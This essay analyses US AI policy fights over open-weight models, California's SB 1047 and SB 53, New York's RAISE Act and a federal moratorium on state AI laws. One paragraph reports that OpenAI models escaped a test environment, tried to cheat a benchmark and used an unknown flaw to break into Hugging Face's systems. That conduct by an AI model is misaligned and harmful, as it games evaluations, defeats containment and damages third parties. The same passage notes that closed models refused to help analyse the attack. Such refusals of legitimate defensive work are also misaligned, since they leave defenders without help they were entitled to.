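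## Support for open-weight models on both sides

Antitrust cases take years, and an administration that inherits one may not want to finish it. Khan, startup investors and many Republicans also backed a quicker way to help new companies compete with the leading AI developers. They said developers should be allowed to publish open-weight models, which anyone can use. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a prompt.

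### What releasing the weights does

Companies that sell closed models keep the weights on servers they control. Customers send requests through a website or an API, which lets one program use another. The companies can raise their prices, refuse a customer or cut off someone who misuses the model.

A developer who publishes the weights gives up these powers. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains that other people can then fine-tune the model, shrink it or merge it with another. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on their own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. All three take far less money, skill and computing power than training a new model. People can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can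 use it without sending patient records to the developer.

Users can also fine-tune away an open-weight model's safeguards and share the altered version. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, usually with clever prompts, but the company that runs a closed model can watch for this and respond. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it and cannot take it back. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Even if a developer removes a model from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, people who already have copies can keep sharing them. NTIA adds that very large models usually run in commercial data centres, where a legal request to stop using a model is more likely to work.

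Opponents of monopoly like open weights because a startup that has its own copy of a model does not depend on a larger company's goodwill. If the supplier of a closed model doubles its price, a startup that uses the model must pay or rebuild its product around another one.

Opponents of regulation like open-weight models because nobody needs permission to build on them. Some commenters to NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. The Abundance Institute (2024), a market-oriented think tank, doubted that officials could define what they wanted to restrict. It expected dozens or even hundreds of degrees of openness, and thought it "difficult if not impossible" to draw a principled line among them.

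### July 2024

Both sides publicly expressed support for open-weight models within a three-week period. On 10 July 2024, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published a post on the models, which the agency has since removed from its website. According to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, the staff concluded that open-weight models could encourage innovation, cut costs and "generally benefit the public", as open-source software had done. They also warned that lower costs help spammers and scammers.

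TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning think tank, praised the post. In *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (2024), its lawyer Andy Jung told the commissioners that they were wise to celebrate open-weight models and not to stigmatise them. He wanted the FTC to deal with misuse through its existing powers over deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Jung preferred this approach to California's SB 1047. Meyer and Tsang (2024) explain in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that the bill's duties to prevent unsafe modifications and allow a full shutdown were hard to apply to published weights.

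JD Vance, who had praised Khan in February, made his own version of the regulatory capture argument at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the day after the FTC post. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he said that chief executives, especially those of large technology companies that already had an advantage in AI, often came to Congress to describe "terrible safety dangers" and ask for quick regulation. He feared that a law passed "under duress from the current incumbents" would benefit those companies and not the American consumer.

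Vance began by saying that chatbots could make it easier for predators to reach children online, which he called a legitimate concern. He worried that such concerns would be used to justify rules that kept new companies out, but he named no rule that had done so.

The witness Vance was questioning, Morgan Reed of the App Association, which represents small software companies, agreed but gave a less sinister explanation. Reed said that large firms face risks worth billions of dollars and naturally want to be sure they can comply. He told another senator that a licensing system would leave "three, four, maybe five competitors". Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, went further than Vance and described an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and Big Tech to crowd out competition.

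Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified at the same hearing. She said large companies should not "grade their own homework" and wanted regulators to set the tests for AI products. Like Vance, she distrusted rules that the companies had shaped, but she wanted more testing, while he feared "preemptive overregulation".

A few days after Vance's exchange with Reed, Donald Trump chose Vance as his running mate. VentureBeat (2024) reports that several people in the technology industry then read Vance's words in the exchange as support for open-weight models, which he had not mentioned. One widely shared view was that "the solution is open source", and a post on X attributed those words to Vance, but VentureBeat could not find them in the transcript.

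Khan argued for open weights in a speech at Y Combinator in San Francisco on 25 July. In the speech, published as *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she recalled that the free operating system Linux, which programmers began more than 30 years earlier, now runs everything from cloud services to the New York Stock Exchange. She thought open-weight models could do something similar for AI by letting startups spend their capital on products rather than on training a model from scratch, and by freeing them from the "arbitrary whims" of closed developers and cloud companies.

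Khan added three caveats:

- **Companies may open first and close later.** A developer can use openness to attract other developers and grow quickly, and then close its product once its users cannot easily leave. Khan cited the FTC's claim in a lawsuit that Meta let outside developers build apps for Facebook and later restricted the ones that challenged it.
- **Licences may restrict competition.** A developer can publish the weights on terms that stop others from using them to compete in earnest.
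- **Bad actors may misuse the models.** Criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent, including children.

Meta's later conduct bears on the first caveat. Its Llama models had made it the best-known developer of open weights, but in April 2026 it launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026). This matches only part of the pattern Khan described. Meta had not locked developers in, since other laboratories offered open models, and it could not recall the Llama weights that people had already downloaded. Safety researchers worry that open releases can't be undone, but this also gives users some protection if a developer stops releasing open models. Users would still lose access to newer versions, and old models lose their value quickly.

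Rules for frontier models also can't easily address the misuse that Khan described. NTIA notes that people make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using models with far fewer than 10 billion parameters, the size at which it considered a model potentially dangerous to national security.

NTIA published its report on 30 July. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. It weighed three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out for the future.

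The agency based this judgement on marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing the weights adds to that already posed by closed models and other technology. If a criminal can already find instructions through a web search, an open model that repeats them adds little risk. NTIA could not say whether open models helped attackers more than defenders, or whether they made it much easier to produce biological weapons.

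NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if the danger crossed them. Collecting evidence could include compulsory audits, even of closed models, because their abilities are a good guide to what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability's appearance in the best closed models and its arrival in open ones. Restrictions work best during that interval, since nobody can remove an ability from weights that are already public.

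In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. If a closed model gained a dangerous hacking ability in January, an open model would probably have it between May and August. Few legislatures can collect evidence, debate it and pass a law in that time. Monitoring could therefore work only if officials prepared their response in advance, but NTIA admitted in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them.

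NTIA's conclusion had broad support. The Open Technology Institute, a programme that promotes fair access to digital technology, welcomed it in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). The AI Alliance also welcomed it. Waiting for evidence suited both people who wanted no restrictions and people who wanted the government to build expertise first.

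### The letter of July 2026

Two years later, a Chinese model made the argument urgent again. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, an open-weight model, surprised Silicon Valley by performing almost as well as the leading American models. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

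On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Meta, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the defence software company Palantir, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Microsoft said more than 270 organisations had joined by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

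The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue that the government should not ban open-weight models, because people defending computer systems need AI as capable as the attackers'.

The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. American officials had accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models. The signatories want narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying, not sweeping restrictions on the technique.

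Much of this could have come from Khan's speech, including the claim that competition keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands". The two texts differ most on what threatens competition.

| Issue | Khan, July 2024 | Letter, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer opens first and closes later | Enforcers must watch for it | No mention |
| Licence terms that hinder competitors | Crucial | No mention |
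| Misuse by criminals or attackers | Already happening | A real risk, but no reason for prohibition |
| Scarce computing power | An inquiry into cloud partnerships and a suit against a chip merger | More access for startups and researchers |
| Personal data | Action against companies that change their terms to collect more | Customers can keep control of their own data |

The letter doesn't criticize any large technology company, which is unsurprising given its signatories. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the original 25, and the list in Microsoft's August copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Ten days before the letter, Khan said in an interview, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), that during her last period at the FTC the agency had been hearing concerns about Nvidia as a "core gatekeeper" and about privileged access for the largest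 cloud companies.

These companies have a commercial reason to want free models. A customer who pays nothing for a model still needs chips and data centres to run it, and has more money left to spend on them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) similarly suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because they sell mostly closed models and signed anyway. But signing required little of them, as the letter does not commit any company to publishing its weights.

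Marc Andreessen used Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to attack advocates of safety rules, but it also applies to this coalition. Mozilla and academic researchers may sincerely value openness, while chip sellers and investors profit from it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. The companies' motives therefore do not show whether restrictions would be wise.

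### The safety objection and the replies

Dario Amodei answered the letter three days later in a post that Anthropic (2026) published. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

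Amodei's objection concerned the most capable models. Open weights are very hard to safeguard or monitor, and nobody can withdraw them if a danger emerges later. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and feared that in biology it would help attackers more. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

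He proposed compulsory testing for biological, cyber and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Defenders of open weights reply that closed models can also fail. The signatories note that thieves can breach closed models and that outsiders cannot easily detect their faults. They add that relying on a few closed models creates critical points of failure, whereas thousands of researchers can inspect an open model and fix its weaknesses. Nvidia argued in its own announcement that misuse is not unique to open systems.

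An incident in July 2026 gave defenders of open-weight models a good example. Axios reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, used an unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack, so it used open models on its own machines.

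The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can switch off or restrict. It is a poor guide to biology, because a security team can often repair a software flaw within days of understanding it, while a new vaccine takes longer to distribute. The incident also provides no evidence of how often people would misuse open models, since no one did so in this case.

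Another reply is that if China keeps publishing capable weights, US restrictions on American developers will not make those weights unavailable. NTIA made the same point in 2024. Amodei accepts it in part, writing that testing would have to be global to work and that China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. Hedlin concludes instead that the US government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones.

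Amodei's tests would be the same for open and closed models, but the developer of an open-weight model would have fewer ways to respond to a failure. A closed model's developer could add filters, monitor requests or sell only to vetted customers. These measures can't be relied on once the weights are released, so an open-weight developer might have to keep them private. Compulsory testing could therefore end open releases at the frontier without a ban, and customers would have to go to companies such as Anthropic. Critics can fairly say this would benefit incumbents, though stopping the releases would also be the intended result if the models really were that dangerous. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make open weights safer, which would ease this conflict if it succeeds.

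The federal government has so far tended to favour open-weight models. In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary review of the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites people familiar with the plan as saying that it would exempt open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers models made by US companies. The plan would therefore place the burden of review on the sellers of the leading closed models but spare their American open-weight rivals, which is the opposite of what the capture charge predicts.

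In September, Bolt repeated the conservative charge that large AI companies wanted federal regulation to limit open-source AI, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall. A month later, the conservative Manhattan Institute proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington was restricting government purchases of Chinese open-weight models, but had imposed no general ban even on these. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

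### Where support for openness ends

Khan told her Y Combinator audience that openness was "just one way" to give startups a fair chance, and she listed others. The FTC had banned noncompete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, though a federal court set the ban aside the month after her speech. The agency was also continuing its inquiry into cloud partnerships and warning large companies not to quietly change their terms of service to collect more personal data. Khan considered that practice both an invasion of privacy and an unfair advantage over smaller competitors.

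She wanted these measures because a free model removes only some of the obstacles a startup faces. A startup that builds a legal assistant on one, for example, saves the cost of training but must still rent computing power, perhaps from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell their own AI services. It must also compete with those companies for engineers, and it may have to reach customers through an app store or search engine that a competitor owns. NTIA likewise warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is. It expected companies that build products on top of models to benefit most, and thought open weights might not affect competition to build the most advanced models.

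In her 2026 interview with Krugman, Khan still described open models as an input to competition. She also questioned whether companies that control a bottleneck, such as cloud computing, should be allowed to compete in the markets that depend on it. A company that sells computing power has less reason to want efficient models, because customers using them would buy less. Khan thought the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose much more efficient model rivalled American ones, had exposed this conflict of interest.

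Reed, the witness who had agreed with Vance, took the opposite view of the same companies. In written testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 118-732*, he opposed both licences for AI models and Khan's inquiry into cloud partnerships. He said his members were customers of the large companies and benefited from those companies' investment and from services that combine computing power with models. Some members fine-tune open models and others license closed ones, which in his view showed that the market was already competitive. He compared limiting the cloud companies to barring established carmakers from building self-driving cars.

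Jung praised open weights as a technology that government should encourage, though he would at least use consumer protection law against scams that open models make easier. Reed cited open weights as evidence that government does not need to interfere with the cloud companies. Khan wanted startups to have open models, and she wanted the FTC to investigate the companies that rent startups the computers to run them.

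## California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from frontier models. The legislature debated it that summer, while Khan and startup investors were praising open-weight models, and passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Organisations register their positions on California bills, so SB 1047 provides better evidence than any speech of whether left and right had joined against safety regulation. They mostly had not. Libertarians and investors opposed the bill, but one group worried about concentrated economic power co-sponsored it, and a leading antimonopoly organisation offered conditional support.

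### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which until 2027 were those trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, also counted as a developer. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. Meta's largest model in July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the 10^26 threshold.

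The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
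- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol that described its tests, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and any copies of the model or its derivatives that the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers.

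The bill did not require a licence, which Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate in 2023. A developer that judged its model safe could release it without an official's approval. According to LAist, Wiener said the bill was meant to codify safety testing that companies had already promised to governments.

The attorney general could sue over violations and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Unlike the cost of an audit, the maximum penalty grew with the developer's investment. If the computing power cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

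### What the August amendments removed

Many criticisms of SB 1047 concern an earlier text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analyses the bill as it stood in June, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces later analyses from July and August. The main changes between those texts and the final bill were these:

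| Provision | June and July 2024 | Final bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division that could charge fees | No division; an existing agency writes regulations, and a new board approves them |
| Yearly report | A certification under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance to the attorney general |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
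| Fine-tuned models | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |
| Shutdown | Any covered model | Only models the developer controls |
| Compulsory audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would ask what a careful developer would have done, and could compare the defendant's precautions with those of its rivals. Most of the changes made the bill less demanding, although the audits would have started two years earlier.

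Anthropic had asked for some of these changes. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Consumer Watchdog, which supported the bill, complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that it had come out "with a little less teeth" after suggestions from Anthropic.

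Anthropic's role in amending the bill resembles the capture that the AI Now Institute describes, in which a company helps write a rule and weakens it. But the amendments also removed the perjury clause and narrowed the shutdown duty, changes that Anthropic's critics among startup investors had wanted too. The amendments are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was shaping the bill to disadvantage its smaller competitors.

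### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

On 1 July Wiener published a letter answering what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August, setting out the investors' case in detail. Several of its objections were correct about the bill's text at the time, before the August amendments.

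Wiener had written that startups faced no new liability because the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz answered that even young startups "routinely exceed this threshold", citing the many AI startups that had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, so a startup that raised $150 million and spent $60 million of it on training one model would not have been covered.

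The firm also warned that the thresholds would eventually cover many startups, because the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The firm was counting the operations used to train models from scratch, for which the threshold was more than three times as high. The dollar threshold would also have helped startups as computing power became cheaper. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* even suggests that it might have made the law ineffective, if companies learned to build frontier models for less than $100 million.

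The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so cheaper computing power could have brought smaller companies under the law. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum.

On competition, the letter made the fixed-cost argument that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay for outside counsel. This argument is weak against a bill that covered only companies able to spend $100 million on a single training run.

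Wiener and the firm also disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener said developers could already be sued. The firm replied that contracts govern most software use and usually prevent negligence claims for purely economic loss, whereas the bill added detailed duties and heavy penalties. The firm was right that the penalties were new, but contracts between a developer and its customers would do little to stop claims from strangers injured by a weapon or a cyberattack, whom the bill was mainly meant to protect.

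Andreessen Horowitz also thought the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Those laws punish the attacker but do not require a developer to find out beforehand whether its model would help one. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) similarly objects that the harms were "theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but that is weak evidence against a bill aimed at models more powerful than any then available.

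The letter called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch" and warned that hackers could exploit it. Wiener had said that the requirement applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm correctly pointed out that the July definition included this limit for derivatives but not for the original model. The final text extended the limit to the original model.

### Answering for copies

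The firm's last objection was that SB 1047 favoured closed models over open ones. The amended shutdown clause removed one reason for this objection. If Meta published the weights of a covered model, it would have to be able to switch off its own copies but not those on other people's computers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

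A developer could still be held responsible for copies it could not shut down. The bill required it to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its tests had to consider modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Suppose Meta trains a covered model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and publishes the weights. A criminal then fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing, and uses it to do $500 million of damage to a power grid. Meta could not have prevented that use after the release, but the attorney general could argue that Meta should not have released the weights.

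The committee doubted that developers could guarantee much about modified copies. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else fine-tuned its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. Yet a model's behaviour can change after far less training. OpenAI said that its models began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

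The final text may have reduced this problem, perhaps by accident. Read literally, its definition of a derivative excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But a developer could still be responsible if the original model had materially enabled the harm, and still had to test for removed safeguards.

The newsletter Understanding AI compared the duty to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn their trucks into bombs. It expected cautious company lawyers to advise against releasing model weights at all. Not all safety advocates saw this as a defect. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Zvi Mowshowitz told the newsletter.

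So the bill could hurt startups it didn't regulate, because they might lose free access to the most capable models. The AI Alliance warned that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, added that open models help safety research. The charge that the bill protected incumbents was plausible in this respect, although it would have benefited sellers of closed models, not Meta.

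### Who took which side

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it and often help draft it. SB 1047 had three. Two, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, belong to the AI safety movement. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns against concentrated economic power. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's list for its 2 July hearing, which CalMatters reproduces, shows which other groups had joined them.

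| Registered position, July 2024 | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Support | Future of Life Institute, the service workers' union SEIU California, a council of ironworkers' unions, Consumer Watchdog, Latino Community Foundation |
| Support if amended | American Economic Liberties Project, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy |
| Concerns | Meta |
| Oppose unless amended | Google |
| Oppose | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and many startups, IBM, California Chamber of Commerce, R Street Institute, Competitive Enterprise Institute, ALEC Action |

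The American Economic Liberties Project is one of the country's leading antimonopoly organisations and an ally of Lina Khan. The list does not place it among the bill's opponents, and this is the best piece of evidence about the antimonopoly camp. The list predates the August amendments, so it does not show whether the group ultimately supported the bill.

Khan and Wiener both spoke at a Y Combinator event in July, where Wiener faced a sceptical audience. Khan argued for open-weight models, but this does not show that she opposed the bill, since a person can want open models and also want developers to test the largest ones. As a federal official, she did not register a position in Sacramento. The AI Now Institute was not on the June or July lists either, but neither absence is evidence of opposition.

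The right was also less united than the capture charge implies. Free-market groups such as ALEC Action and the Competitive Enterprise Institute opposed the bill, but Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump in July, supported it. The July list included no prominent populist conservative group. When the state Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1, two of its eight Republicans voted for it, one voted against and five did not vote.

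Some Democrats joined the investors. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Democratic congressional leaders among the opponents, alongside Meta and OpenAI. Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, also opposed the bill. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, welcoming the amendments but still finding "substantial problems" with the bill's underlying design. These Democrats were the nearest thing to a left wing in a coalition against SB 1047, but they were closer to the state's technology industry than to the campaign against monopoly.

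Meta's and Google's objections, like OpenAI's lobbying, are hard to reconcile with a16z's theory. The bill's costs to these companies probably outweighed any protection it offered them from startups.

### The antimonopoly case for the bill

Economic Security California Action had its own reasons to sponsor the bill. It told legislators that AI was among America's most concentrated markets because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. These companies also owned businesses that competed with their customers, so they could offer some competitors better prices than others. After the Assembly vote, the group's director, Teri Olle, said it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its power, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

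The June version of the bill would have required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices, and would have forbidden unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting them. A startup renting computing power would have paid the published price even if it competed with the cloud company's own products. Y Combinator opposed the bill but praised its language against anticompetitive conduct.

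The final text omits this rule, the provision that would have most directly helped startups against the largest companies. Yet the debate over SB 1047 remained mostly about safety duties that few startups would have had.

The bill kept a more modest measure, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which would give researchers and startups an alternative to commercial cloud companies. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, praised the idea. The final text required only that a 14-member consortium design a framework for the cluster, and only if the legislature provided funding.

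The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, also warned that CalCompute risked industry capture. It advised legislators not to let the cluster depend on private donations, arguing that the money would probably come from the large companies the bill regulated and could influence the project and future rules. The final bill still allowed the University of California to accept private donations if it hosted the cluster.

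### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16. Newsom vetoed it mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of how they were used. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that a small model used in a dangerous setting would escape the rules, while a large model doing something harmless would face strict ones.

Newsom's reasoning partly conflicts with the investors' objection. They wanted assurance that the law would never reach startups, and a size threshold is the simplest way to give it. A law based on the risk of each use might well have covered a startup that sold a small model to hospitals. His reasoning also fits some dangers better than others. The risk of a medical tool depends heavily on where a hospital uses it, but a model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous wherever the wrong person can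 access it.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, following recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto. Newsom signed it that September. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow safety protocols. Developers must report the most serious safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener's office also announced that the bill would create CalCompute.

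SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or made a developer pay heavily for one: the shutdown requirement, compulsory outside audits, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the general duty of reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late changes weakened SB 53 further by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and letting developers keep risk assessments of their internal models out of public view, with confidential summaries going to the state's emergency office. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation involving a $1 billion model could have reached $100 million.

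New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. Neither state's law gives people injured by a model a new right to sue its developer.

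These changes met most of the investors' specific objections. A startup with little revenue has few duties under SB 53, and a developer that publishes weights does not have to guarantee what others will do with them. The changes did less to meet Newsom's own objection, because the law he signed still selects models by the computing power used to train them. He could reasonably answer that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light.

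The coalition behind the bill also stayed together. Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53, and labour groups and Anthropic supported it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, as did the state Chamber of Commerce, which would have dropped its opposition only if the bill were amended further. People who share AI Now's view of capture had reason to be dissatisfied too, because developers still write the protocols the state judges them by.

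Some opponents objected to state regulation of AI, however mild. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce called for a national approach to avoid fragmented rules, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. Reducing the penalties or exempting startups could not answer this objection, which its supporters took to Washington.

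## The attempts to block state AI laws

The objection that states should not regulate AI separately reached Congress in May 2025, in a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Federal laws often override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress usually sets a national rule when it preempts state laws, as it did for nuclear safety, but the 2025 proposal included no federal rule to replace them.

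### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested the idea at a hearing that month. According to PBS, Sam Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of regulation. House Republicans put a moratorium into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed by 215 to 214 on 22 May. Sullivan (2025) points out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the clause was in a section on modernising federal computer systems.

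The original text, quoted by Hung (2026), barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The version the House approved added that the systems must have "entered into interstate commerce", according to PolitiFact. This hardly narrowed the ban, because most commercial software crosses state lines. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government, *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*, 2025).

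The House text made exceptions for three kinds of law:

- laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or sped up permits for it;
- general laws that treated AI in the same way as other technology with a similar function;
- provisions that carried criminal penalties.

A general law against deceiving customers would therefore have survived, since it applies to employees and chatbots alike, but a law written specifically for chatbots would not have. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids and Consumers* gives the example of a New York proposal that would make chatbot companies provide suicide hotline information when a conversation turns to self-harm. It also lists a California law that requires developers to disclose what data they used to train their models.

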